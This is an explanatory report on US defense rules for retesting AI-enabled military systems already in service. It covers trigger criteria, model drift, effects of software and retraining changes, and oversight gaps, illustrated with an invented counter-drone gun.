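# When to repeat operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled military systems already in service

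## Operational tests, live-fire tests and the duty to plan for repeats

Armed forces test a new weapon or sensor before they issue it to units, and then rely on the results for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that reliance riskier. Developers update the software often, units take the system to new places, enemies adapt, and a model trained on one set of images may do worse on another. Since 9 December 2024, the US Department of Defense has required the officials in charge of AI-enabled systems to decide in advance which events in service should trigger new testing. The department gave them no numerical criteria, so each program has to make most of the hard choices itself.

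The requirement covers operational tests and live-fire tests. Both are easiest to understand beside the tests that a developer runs.

### What the tests measure

Contractors and government engineers use developmental tests to get feedback on a system's design before production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. They can test a single component on a bench, adjust a setting and try again.

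An operational test comes much closer to real use. The Department of Defense sets the general rules for these tests in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Testers must have trained operators use a production-like system in realistic conditions, which include extreme weather, enemy attack and the other equipment the system has to work with. The manufacturer's employees may do only the jobs they will also do once the system is in service. Without that rule, a company's engineers could keep the software working during the test, and the results would reflect help that ordinary units don't have.

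In a live-fire test, testers attack a combat-ready system with the weapons it is likely to meet, or approved stand-ins for them. If the system is itself a weapon, they fire it at realistic targets. Under the same instruction, live-fire testing now also covers cyberattack, lasers, high-power microwaves, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For AI systems, it includes attempts to deceive or corrupt the model. Testers must normally test the complete system, loaded for combat. The Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement where it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and testers then combine trials of components with simulation and, where appropriate, combat data.

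An invented example illustrates the four qualities that these tests assess. Suppose a unit guards an airfield with a gun that shoots down small drones. A camera feeds an AI classifier, which labels each flying object as a drone or something else, and a soldier decides whether to fire.

*Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Because the definition is about the unit, the question is whether the crew with its gun keeps drones off the airfield. *Operational suitability* is the degree to which the unit can keep the system in satisfactory use in the field. It depends on reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the design of the controls. *Survivability* is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. It depends on how easily an enemy can find and engage them, what a hit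 does, and how fast they recover. *Lethality* is the degree to which the weapon destroys or disables its target. Evaluators assess it along with the number of shots needed and the damage to anything nearby.

The AI model's score is different from all of these, though people often quote it as if it were the same. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the companion volume on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines three common scores. Suppose the gun's camera picks up 1,000 objects, of which 50 are drones, and the classifier flags 45 of the drones but also mistakes 19 birds for drones. Its accuracy, the share of all its labels that are right, is (45 + 931) / 1,000, or 97.6%. Its recall, the share of real drones it flags, is 45 / 50, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 45 / 64, or about 70%.

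The soldiers have grown wary of alarms after so many false ones from birds, and they fire in time at only 36 of the 45 drones. They shoot down 27. The gun's lethality per engagement is then 27 / 36, or 75%, and the unit has stopped 27 of 50 drones, or 54%. A developer could honestly report 97.6%, but the airfield's commander needs the 54% figure, which can be found only when troops use the gun against flying targets.

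With AI, the separation between developer and tester extends to data. Under Manual 5000.101, developers and testers share one test dataset so that both score the model the same way. The testers must also hold an independent dataset that the developers never see, because developers who have seen the test data can tune a model to it, even without bad intent. The independent set must not share any items with the other sets, and it must include examples unlike those in training to show how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions. It should also grow over time, which helps anyone who has to repeat the test years later.

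### Who tests and who oversees

The *program manager* is the official responsible for developing, buying and sustaining a system, and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. Under Instruction 5000.98, the manager also ensures that the budget and schedule allow for testing. So the program manager writes the conditions for a repeat test, and the manager's own program has to pay for the test and wait for the result.

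Each military department has an *operational test agency* that plans and runs operational tests. The agency is outside the program manager's chain of command and reports directly to the chief of its service. The three agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. Other organizations are responsible for live-fire testing, and the program manager identifies them for each program.

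The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the *test director*) advises the Secretary of Defense on both kinds of test. The test director chooses which programs go on an oversight list. For each listed program, the director approves the plan for each test and the test strategy, which sets out what testers will test, when, how and with what resources. No operational or live-fire test of a listed program may begin without that approval. The director also reports independently to the Secretary and to Congress, and a major program may not go beyond low-rate production until both have received the report on its first operational test. The instruction contains no comparable restriction tied to repeat tests of a system already in service.

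In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and its oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which drew on a GAO audit. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. Some programs left the list for reasons such as completed testing or cancellation, and others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. In the letter accompanying the audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to guarantee oversight of programs outside the largest class. By the end of August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight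 concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

A program that leaves the list must still plan for repeat tests, because Instruction 5000.98 covers every system that the department buys through its acquisition system, listed or not. But the program loses the outside official who would have read its test strategy and could have rejected it.

### What program managers must write down

The department issued the instruction and five manuals together. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the test director (DOT&E), lists the manuals' subjects as survivability and lethality, test strategies, the validation of simulations, AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and software. The instruction replaced the parts of a 2020 instruction, number 5000.89, that dealt with operational and live-fire testing. The new instruction refers to the AI manual as "5000.97", but the manual was published as 5000.101, and 5000.97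 is an older instruction on digital engineering.

Paragraph 3.7.a(3) of Manual 5000.101 contains the most important sentence on repeat tests. It requires the program manager to develop a strategy and plan for sustaining the system after deployment. The plan must include the criteria that will trigger operational testing, live-fire testing and reporting on the system's performance in service, though it is less clear what kind of reporting is meant. The same paragraph calls for a long-term plan that considers whether the program can build data pipelines, so that developers can update the AI as missions change.

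Under paragraph 4.1.a(9), the test strategy must include the measures of effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality that testers will need to evaluate again during service, because the system evolves and the threat changes quickly. The manual gives new sensors, new data and new data feeds as examples of how a system evolves. Under paragraph 4.1.a(11), the strategy must also include a monitoring plan to identify and deal with changes to the design or the environment that may require more testing.

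For the counter-drone gun, the list of measures might include the share of drones stopped at night, the number of false alarms per day and the rounds fired per drone destroyed. The monitoring plan might have the unit log each software version and camera model, the types of drone it encounters, and the seasons when large birds pass through.

Together, these provisions imply a procedure. Someone watches the system under the monitoring plan and compares any change with the criteria. If the change meets one of them, testers repeat the listed measures. The manual never sets out these steps in order, and it divides the parts between two documents. The measures and the monitoring plan belong in the test strategy, while the criteria belong in the program manager's sustainment plan. The test director approves test strategies and test plans, but sustainment plans are not on the list of documents that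 need approval. A program could therefore meet the manual's written requirements with criteria that the test director never sees. A careful program would also write the criteria into the test strategy.

Testers also have duties after a system is fielded. Operational test agencies must help evaluate any change in effectiveness or suitability, whether from a deliberate update of the model or from drift, a gradual change in the model's inputs or performance in service. Both they and the live-fire organizations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly and must support monitoring of the fielded system, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version of the software when performance becomes a problem.

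Instruction 5000.98 contains a parallel duty for all systems, with or without AI. Paragraph 3.7.a(14) requires the program manager, in coordination with the operational test agency and the live-fire organizations, to develop "a process, metrics, and trigger criteria" for evaluating drift or degradation throughout the system's service. The AI manual incorporates the program manager's duties under the instruction, so this duty to coordinate also applies to AI programs.

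Paragraph 3.7.a(14) is also the source of the idea of measurable triggers, but its wording is weaker than summaries of it suggest. The first sentence requires criteria and gives as examples the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, such as a change of mission. The second sentence gives a reason for making the criteria "clear and quantifiable", which is that the program will then manage its resources more efficiently while still understanding how the system performs and where its limits lie. This supports using numbers but hardly requires them. A program manager who wrote "retest after significant degradation" would arguably have complied, but nobody could tell afterwards whether the condition had been met, so the criterion would be of little use to the testers or the unit.

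### The official grounds for testing again

US rules call an operational test that follows the initial one a follow-on operational test. Under paragraph 3.3.j(4) of Instruction 5000.98, such a test evaluates changes in effectiveness, suitability, survivability or lethality that arise from any of five causes. It may also check that earlier faults are gone. The right-hand column applies each cause to the invented gun.

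| Ground for a follow-on operational test | What it might mean for the counter-drone gun |
|---|---|
| Modification of the system | The program installs a new camera or a new version of the classifier |
| Observed degradation in performance | Crews find that the gun misses more drones than it did a year ago |
| New or emerging operational environment | The unit moves from a desert airfield to a snowy coast |
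| New mission | Commanders start to use the gun to protect moving convoys |
| New threat or target | The enemy flies drones that resemble gulls |
| Verification that earlier deficiencies are gone | The maker reports a cure for a fault that the first test exposed |

This is the closest thing to an official checklist for writing trigger criteria. If a program's criteria covered software updates in detail but omitted new threats, a comparison with the table would reveal the gap. However, the paragraph lists these grounds as purposes for testing and does not require a test whenever one of them occurs. A new camera bracket, for example, is a modification of the system, but it would not justify assembling troops and target drones on a test range. The trigger criteria have to separate the modifications that matter from those that do not, and the paragraph does not explain how.

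The list of grounds for a follow-on test also does not fully match the examples in paragraph 3.7.a(14), because it omits the passage of time, which that paragraph gives as a possible trigger. A program that wants to test every two years regardless of what happens can cite paragraph 3.7.a(14) but not the list. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that a fixed date prompts someone to look for degradation or change, and what they find provides the ground for a test.

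The instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of systems that evolve quickly, such as AI-enabled systems, but does not define the phrase. The drafters presumably meant smaller, more frequent tests than the traditional single large event. The provisions on follow-on tests do not cover some fast acquisition routes. Live-fire testing has no separate list of grounds for repeating tests, only a general requirement that survivability and lethality testing continue while the system is in service.

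### What the rules leave out

Neither document sets any threshold for repeating a test, whether for loss of accuracy, the age of a test result, the size of a software change or statistical confidence. The rules also set no deadline for the new test once a criterion is met, and they do not settle whether troops may keep using the system in the meantime.

This restraint is reasonable because the same rules govern the gun, a program that predicts when engines will fail, and a missile defense network. A five-point drop in accuracy could be trivial for one and disastrous for another, so a single figure would be wrong for nearly all of them. The instruction therefore bases the amount of testing on a risk assessment for each program.

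The weakness is that the program manager drafts the criteria, and a strict threshold means more tests, higher costs and perhaps an unwelcome finding. The manager must coordinate with the operational test agency, which offers some protection, but the agency cannot veto the criteria. The December 2024 rules could have let each program choose its own numbers and still required every program to state a number, with its reasons, in a document that an independent official must approve.

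The AI manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled, because testers have the most mature procedures for it. The gun's classifier is a typical example. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It also excludes "other advanced types of AI", which it does not define. The department promised to update the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. Although the manual excludes generative AI, it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, the invented or nonsensical output that generative models are known for.

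The excluded systems must still be tested. A drone that learned to maneuver by reinforcement learning is still a system under Instruction 5000.98, so its program manager must still provide the process, metrics and trigger criteria required by paragraph 3.7.a(14). The six grounds for a follow-on test also apply wherever the drone's acquisition route allows such a test. But the manual's more specific requirements, including the list of measures to take again and the monitoring plan, do not apply. The excluded systems therefore have less detailed rules on repeat testing than other AI, even though testers understand them least.

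### Present status

Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 were both still in force, unamended, in the summer of 2026. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a public list of its instructions, *DoW Issuances*. That list has entries as recent as 28 August 2026 and shows Instruction 5000.98 with its original date and no change number. The department's list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to 10 July 2026 and shows the same for Manual 5000.101. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's acquisition staff, keeps a separate *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Its newest entry is from April 2026, and it has none for Instruction 5000.98 after December 2024.

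According to GAO, as of March 2026 the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering planned to revise the department's test policies with the test director by the end of the year. From late 2026 onwards, anyone citing a paragraph number should therefore check the official lists first. The pressure for the revision comes from GAO's recommendations and a memorandum from Hegseth, which have little to do with fielded systems. GAO's 13 recommendations cover bringing testers into acquisition planning early, testing in repeated cycles during development, using digital replicas of systems and collecting user feedback. None concerns retest triggers. In the memorandum, issued in November 2025, Hegseth directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The revised policies could leave the trigger provisions as they are or trim them as part of that streamlining.

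## What a retest trigger is and why test results expire

A retest trigger is a condition set in advance. When it occurs, someone must decide whether to test the system again. US rules require such triggers but do not define a good one. A usable trigger needs five parts: something people can observe, a threshold, a required response, a named decision-maker and a deadline.

The invented counter-drone gun shows why each part matters. Suppose its initial operational test took place at a desert airfield, by day and in summer, with four models of small drone playing the enemy. The classifier recognized 180 of 200 hostile drones (90%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 200 harmless objects (5%). A first attempt at a trigger might read:

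> The program will consider further testing if the classifier's performance declines significantly or the threat evolves.

This names no measurement and no amount of decline. Threats always evolve, so on one reading the condition has already occurred, and on another it never will. A single meeting would also satisfy the duty to "consider". A usable version is longer:

> On the first day of each quarter, the unit's air defense officer scores the classifier on the last 100 hostile drones confirmed from radar and video recordings. If it recognized fewer than 80, the commander of the operational test agency decides within 14 days whether to repeat all or part of the recognition trial, and gives written reasons. If the commander has not decided by then, the full trial goes ahead. Any trial begins within 90 days.

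The officer works from recordings because crews who counted only the drones they had noticed would leave out many that the classifier missed. The figure of 80 is illustrative. A real threshold has to be far enough below 90 that results would seldom fall to it by chance alone. Making the trial automatic removes the easiest way to avoid a retest, which is to keep putting off the decision.

### Decisions that resemble a retest

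A scheduled test milestone is set in a program's original plan and happens whether or not anything has changed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, describes the Air Force's traditional sequence, in which a system passes its developmental and operational tests and then goes to units. The service declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the system, and a full operating capability sometimes several years later. Testing and development end at full operating capability, and retest triggers matter most in the years after that.

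After changing a system, engineers run a regression test to check that what worked before still works. The National Academies note that most fielded models do not learn in use. Anyone who retrains one, however, must run regression tests on it. For the gun, this might take an afternoon with stored images. A pass would show that the new classifier handles the old images as well as its predecessor did, but not how it handles a new kind of drone.

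An order to stop using the system protects people immediately, before anyone knows what went wrong. If the gun fires at a friendly aircraft, the commander can switch it off at once and decide later whether to retest it. A recognition rate of 78%, on the other hand, may justify a trial even if the gun stays in service because the airfield has nothing better.

Renewed certificates and approvals are easy to confuse with a retest. A safety certificate records that a system meets a standard, and the Department of Defense manual on AI treats certifications as a separate task for the program manager. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a guide to responsible AI, quotes the department's directive on those weapons. The directive requires a new senior review of a variant when its algorithms, missions, environments,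 targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Nearly the same changes justify a retest, but officials who rely on old test data can renew an approval without getting the new evidence about the weapon that a test would produce.

### The argument for retesting

The case for testing a fielded system again rests on four premises:

1. A test supports a claim about one configuration of a system, in the conditions that testers sampled.
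2. Service takes the system outside those conditions.
3. Nobody can safely infer how a learned model will perform there.
4. Commanders go on relying on the original claim.

Commanders therefore need either new evidence or a narrower claim. The result is still an accurate record of the test, in which the gun recognized 180 of 200 drones, but it has expired as a guide to how the gun performs today.

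Even the mix of objects in a test affects its result. In the gun's test, half of the objects were drones, and 180 of the 190 alarms (95%) were real. At an airfield where only 50 of every 1,000 objects are drones, the same error rates would produce 45 real alarms and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the alarms would be wrong even though the gun had not changed. Some developers state the limits of their tests openly. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026), on recognizing drones by their radio signals, presents its results as validation of a method, not as proof that the detector would work on all drones of the type it covers.

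A system in service will almost certainly meet conditions eventually that its tests didn't cover. The National Academies call it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and an operational test usually samples fewer conditions than a training set does. But a particular gun can stay within its tested conditions for a long time. If it remains at the same airfield and faces the same four drone models in the same weather, its old test result may still be valid.

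The argument depends mostly on the premise about inference, and research on drone detection provides direct evidence for it. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained the same detector on different collections of infrared images and tested each version on all of them. They scored each version from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines missed drones and false alarms. One version scored 0.747 on new images from its own collection and 0.732 on a collection from Hamburg, so a tester might have concluded that it would work well on other collections too. On another collection, filmed from the air and partly rendered in artificial colors, it scored 0.010 and missed 99.9% of the drones. The study could not separate the effect of the colors from that of the viewpoint.

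The Hamburg images also allowed a fairer comparison, because two cameras had filmed the same flights. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.614 on the second camera's, almost as well as the 0.625 of a detector trained on the second. But a detector trained on the second camera's images scored 0.459 on the first camera's, about a third lower than the 0.690 of a detector trained on the first. Performance can also improve in a new setting. The detector trained on the aerial images did better on the Hamburg collection than the one trained on Hamburg itself. These were research models trained on public data, and they judged each frame separately, so a fielded gun with radar and tracking software might suffer less. The premise still holds as long as nobody can tell beforehand whether performance will collapse.

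Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried several ways of preparing a model for future data by combining or extrapolating its past versions. None consistently beat using the latest version. They conclude that "the future can be arbitrarily different" without strong assumptions about how the data will change.

Test results may well remain useful for longer, however, when a system uses a more general model. *DroneGround* (2026) describes a model that combines vision and language to identify what a drone is carrying. One stage of its training excluded all gun-related payloads, yet the model handled them far better than a detector limited to fixed categories. It often did so by giving a vaguer description, such as "drone carrying a payload", which is more useful than no report but doesn't tell a crew whether the payload is a gun. Testing is still needed to establish how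 much longer results remain useful for more general models.

The argument depends on people relying on the old claim, which seldom gets much attention. An outdated figure would do little harm if crews judged the gun entirely by their own experience. But a unit that receives the gun for the first time has no such experience, so its commander will use the 90% figure to decide how many guns to place and how many soldiers to post beside them.

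Narrowing the claim is often cheaper than retesting. The program could tell units that the gun recognizes four drone models 90% of the time, by day, in the desert. This is accurate and costs nothing, but a commander on a snowy coast would have no recognition rate for those conditions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often units will use the gun there and what a missed drone could destroy.

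### Two objections

Conventional weapons seem to face the same problem. Propellant deteriorates in storage, soldiers take rifles to places colder than the test range, and enemies improve their armor. People don't say that a rifle's test results have expired for these reasons, so it is unclear why they should say it about a classifier's.

This objection is largely right, because the premises about sampling, service conditions and reliance apply to a rifle as much as to a classifier. The difference is in how easily engineers can infer performance under untested conditions. An engineer who has fired a rifle at 20°C and at −20°C can usually estimate how it will behave at zero, because the physics is familiar and performance tends to change smoothly. The National Academies draw the same contrast, noting that all sensors produce noisy data, but theorists do not understand well what many AI models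 do when data are noisy or corrupted, and the models often show "non-intuitive and brittle failure modes."

Test results for AI tend to expire sooner and with less warning than results for other systems, but the difference is one of degree. May Casterline, who co-chaired the study, told Federal News Network that AI "constantly needs to be retrained" and that testing must continue for as long as a system is in use. Some systems do need that, but there is little reason to repeat a trial when neither the model nor its surroundings have changed.

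The other, more cynical objection is that a program manager who must write a trigger can include all five parts and still write one that never fires. The manager could set the threshold as low as 40% recognition, or apply the rule only in quarters with 500 confirmed drones at an airfield that gets 20.

The definition alone cannot prevent this, but it lets a reviewer check a trigger by imagining a bad year and working out when the trigger would fire. The usable trigger above would respond slowly to a sudden drop in recognition. Suppose the airfield sees 20 hostile drones a quarter, and recognition falls from 90% to 50%. After one quarter, the last 100 drones include 80 from before the drop, of which the classifier recognized about 72, and 20 from after it, of which it recognized about 10. The total is 82, so the trigger does not fire. After two quarters the total is 74, and the trigger fires.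 By then the classifier has missed about 20 drones since the drop. A reviewer might therefore ask for a shorter window, or for a second trigger that does not depend on counting drones.

### Events, measurements and dates

Triggers differ in what sets them off, and each kind has its own blind spot.

| Kind of trigger | Example for the gun | What people must know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
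| Event | The maker installs a new camera | That the change took place | Changes that nobody noticed or reported |
| Measurement | The classifier recognizes fewer than 80 of the last 100 drones | What each object really was | Weakness in conditions that have not yet arisen |
| Calendar | Eighteen months have passed since the last trial | The date | Anything that goes wrong before the date |

An event trigger can prompt a retest before performance drops, because program staff know about a change such as a new camera before it makes the gun miss any drones. A measurement trigger works only after some drones have got through, but it catches a decline from any cause, including causes nobody thought to list.

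Measurement triggers can also give false alarms. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared rules for deciding when to update a model, each with a limited number of updates. Rules that reacted to a rising error rate often used most of their updates on random noise before any real change occurred. On card transaction records, of which only 3.5% were fraudulent, a standard statistical detector used all its updates on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Hostile drones may be just as rare among the objects that the gun's camera picks up. The same detector largely failed to detect gradual change in other data, so an alarm that is sensitive to sudden failures can still miss slow decline.

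### What the passage of time stands for

A classifier will give the same answer to the same image in ten years if nobody alters its software. So when Instruction 5000.98 lists the passage of time as a possible retest trigger, time must be a proxy for changes that nobody observed.

Test results can expire even when no one has updated the AI model. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to quality control in machine learning, points out that sensors and computing hardware age. A gun's lens may also get scratched, experienced crews leave, and the enemy replaces its drones a few at a time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) examines AI agents, which carry out tasks over many sessions and store information between them. These agents can become less reliable while the underlying model stays frozen, because their stored memory drifts, and an inspector who checked only the model's version number would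 miss the change.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to measure how fast models age, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They trained four common types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairings, they simulated 20,000 deployments, in which a model learned from one year of data and then made predictions at some later date. Performance declined with age in 91% of the pairings, even though they had deliberately chosen data without abrupt changes.

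How models decline matters more for setting retest triggers than the headline figure. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then failed sharply, while a simple linear model remained accurate throughout. Since both models used the same data, Vela and colleagues argue that data drift alone is not enough to determine when to check a model. But all of their models forecast numbers, and a classifier that recognizes objects could age differently.

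In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, then tested them on later years. The most accurate type of network began at about 93% accuracy and lost almost 14 points, while the simplest began at 69% and lost 7. A high initial score is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last, though the better network was still well ahead on average after its decline. In the same study, most models that sorted scientific papers by topic lost only about 3 points.

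A single model can also become outdated faster at some tasks than at others. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) compared older and newer models that match images with text. The older ones did about 4% worse on motor vehicles but about as well as the newer ones on one large collection of photographs. The gun might likewise keep recognizing birds for decades but recognize drones only until their designs change.

*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) examined this kind of decline in software that picks out names in text, using a test already some 20 years old. Most of the loss came from change in the language over time. Little came from overuse of the test, which can exaggerate the decline if developers tune their models to the test and inflate the original score.

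### The case against fixed intervals

None of these studies gives a retest interval that would suit every system. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that medical models tested at a second hospital had lost between 2.64% and 11.5% of their performance after two years, depending on the training method. An interval short enough for the models that declined most would waste money on retesting those that declined least. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) finds that the best schedule for updates depends on what an update costs, how serious mistakes are and how the model will perform in the future. The same factors apply to retests, and they differ between a gun and a program that orders spare parts.

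A test held at the same time each year can miss errors that occur in other seasons. Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even in data with no visible seasons. If testers return to an AI-enabled gun only in July, they will never see how it performs in winter light or during the October bird migration.

Yet schedules do better in direct comparisons than these criticisms suggest. For models that stay frozen between updates, as most fielded models do, Dasari found that a blind schedule was roughly 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than both reactive rules on artificial data when change was sudden or gradual. The reactive rules did better only when conditions alternated between two states. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result for reactive rules, using models that forecast computer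 load at the bank ING. In most cases, updating a model only after a detector signaled change was about as accurate as updating it monthly, but the monthly schedule was more accurate where the data changed quickly.

Both studies show that relying entirely on an alarm is risky, because the alarm may fail to go off. They do not show that armed forces should run full trials on a fixed schedule, because they concern retraining, which repairs a model, whereas a retest only reveals its condition. Retraining also costs far less than assembling troops, drones and a range.

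For the gun, a sensible compromise is to set a maximum age for the test result. When the result reaches that age, the named official must check for unreported changes and decide whether a trial is needed, even if no other retest trigger has occurred. Eighteen months would be a reasonable starting point because successive checks would alternate between summer and winter. The program should shorten the interval if the enemy changes its drones every few months, but should leave enough time to plan a trial, run it and report the results before the next check is due.

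## Changes to software, training data or the AI model

Deciding which software changes should trigger a retest is much harder than listing software changes as a trigger. A program that ran a trial after every update would never finish testing, and choosing updates by the number of changed lines of code would often lead it to test the wrong ones.

In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace which functions depend on an altered line of code and test those functions. An AI model's behavior comes mostly from its parameters, the numbers (often many millions) set during training. Retraining can change all of them without changing the code. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense warns that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the rest of the system and on operating conditions.

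A small change in a classifier's scores can cause a large drop in recognition if many of the scores are just above the cut-off. Suppose the counter-drone gun's classifier gives each object a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.50 or above. It recognized 180 of 200 drones in its original test, but 30 of those, mostly distant ones, scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the other 150 scored above 0.60. A change that lowers every score by 0.05 would put all 30 below the cut-off, and recognition would fall from 90% to 75%.

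### From a bug fix to a new model

A bug fix outside the AI can change the AI's output if it alters the data the AI receives. Correcting the ammunition counter is probably safe, but suppose a programmer repairs the routine that shrinks each camera frame before the classifier receives it. The old routine left jagged edges, and the classifier had learned to recognize drones partly by those edges. The new images look better to a person, but the classifier's scores drop by 0.05. A regression test that feeds already-shrunk images to the classifier would miss this because it bypasses the repaired routine. To catch the drop, testers have to replay raw recordings through the whole chain, from camera to alarm.

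A new sensor changes every image, and in infrared experiments by Lenhard, Kels and Koch, a different camera alone could lower a detector's score by about a third. Testers also lose their least expensive check, replaying stored recordings, because all of those recordings come from the old camera. The program could mount both cameras on one gun for a few weeks so that testers can compare them on the same drones.

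Retraining on new data often changes more than the developers intended. Suppose a classifier recognizes 45 of the 50 drones of each of four types in its original test. Developers then retrain it with added images of a new drone and repeat the test. It now recognizes 49 of 50 for three of the types but only 35 of 50 for the fourth. The overall rate has risen from 90% to 91%, but the rate for the fourth type has fallen from 90% to 70%, and an enemy who notices will send drones of that type.

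Developers compress a model to fit it onto a smaller or slower computer, for example when they move the gun to a vehicle. They may store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values, or delete parameters that seem to contribute little. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compressed image classifiers kept almost the same overall accuracy but did much worse on a small subset of images, often unusual ones. For the gun, those could be images of drones half hidden by trees. The manual requires evaluators to consider the effects of compression and conversion when a program puts a model on different platforms. They need to test the compressed file on the gun's own computer, because it may perform differently from the full model.

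Some systems also contain a language model, which follows instructions written in ordinary text, called a *prompt*. Suppose the program adds a language model to summarize radar, weather and flight-plan data for the crew. Someone later adds "Mention only confirmed threats" to the prompt because the summaries are too long. The model may now leave out an unidentified object that is heading for the fuel tanks. A change log that tracks only code and model parameters would not record the edit to the prompt.

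A changed data feed can do similar damage. If the radar's owner switches its speed readings from knots to meters per second, a drone flying at 60 knots appears in the data as 31, and the software might classify it as a bird. The owner may work for another program and not know that the gun uses the feed.

When a program replaces the whole model, the old test results still provide some evidence about the gun's barrel, ammunition and mount, but almost none about recognition. The crew's experience also loses some of its value, because soldiers learn when to doubt a classifier, perhaps at dusk or when gulls are about, and a new model makes different mistakes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of person and AI perform worse, because it introduces errors where users had come to trust the AI. Only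 a trial with trained crews can reveal this, since a test on stored images leaves the crew out. That is a good reason to treat a replacement as grounds for an operational test even when the new model scores better.

### Why two training runs produce different models

Even if developers retrain a model with identical data and code, they may get a different model. The manual tells testers to allow for this.

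Training normally starts from random parameter values. The software then shows the model small batches of examples in random order and adjusts the parameters after each batch, so two runs differ from the start. Developers can fix the random choices by setting a *seed*, the number from which the computer generates them, but the hardware may still introduce differences. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order, and the tiny differences can grow over millions of adjustments.

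A large model has many possible settings that fit the training data about equally well, so separate training runs can produce models that behave differently on inputs the data didn't cover. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained dozens of copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed considerably more when the images were degraded, for example by pixelation.

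A test result therefore applies only to the trained file that was tested, not to every file produced by the same training process. A supplier's assurance that a model was rebuilt from the same data does not show that the old result still applies. The unit's log should identify the exact file on each gun. Testers can also use the variation between copies to decide which conditions need a trial. If developers train five copies and they disagree sharply on images of drones in snow, nobody should rely on any of them in snow without a trial.

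### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) sets separate rules for weapons with autonomous functions. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The gun is semi-autonomous because a soldier decides whether to fire. The directive's testing rules apply to every acquisition route and to programs that are not on the test director's oversight list.

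After the initial operational test, further changes must be tested to ensure that they have not degraded "critical safety features". Some of the rules concern *operating states*, which are modes such as searching, tracking and ready to fire. The *state transition matrix* sets out which state can follow which. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required a "regression test", but the current version no longer uses the phrase.

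| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Software after a change | A regression test, automated where feasible | Tests by the "best-available" means and methods, automated where feasible |
| What those tests must identify | New operating states and changes in the state transition matrix | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
| A new or revised operating state | Must undergo integrated testing | Must undergo tailored additional testing, as the test director directs |
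| A change in the state transition matrix | May require a follow-on operational test of the whole system, as the test director directs | The same |

Most programs would still run a regression test to meet the 2023 wording. The bigger difference is that a new operating state is now tested only if the test director orders it, and the director's office has fewer people to do so. The Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

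The required check also covers only safety features, so a retrained classifier could pass it even if it missed many more drones and made the gun less effective. To justify a new test for that kind of decline, testers would have to rely on Instruction 5000.98, which lists modification of a system among the grounds for a follow-on operational test.

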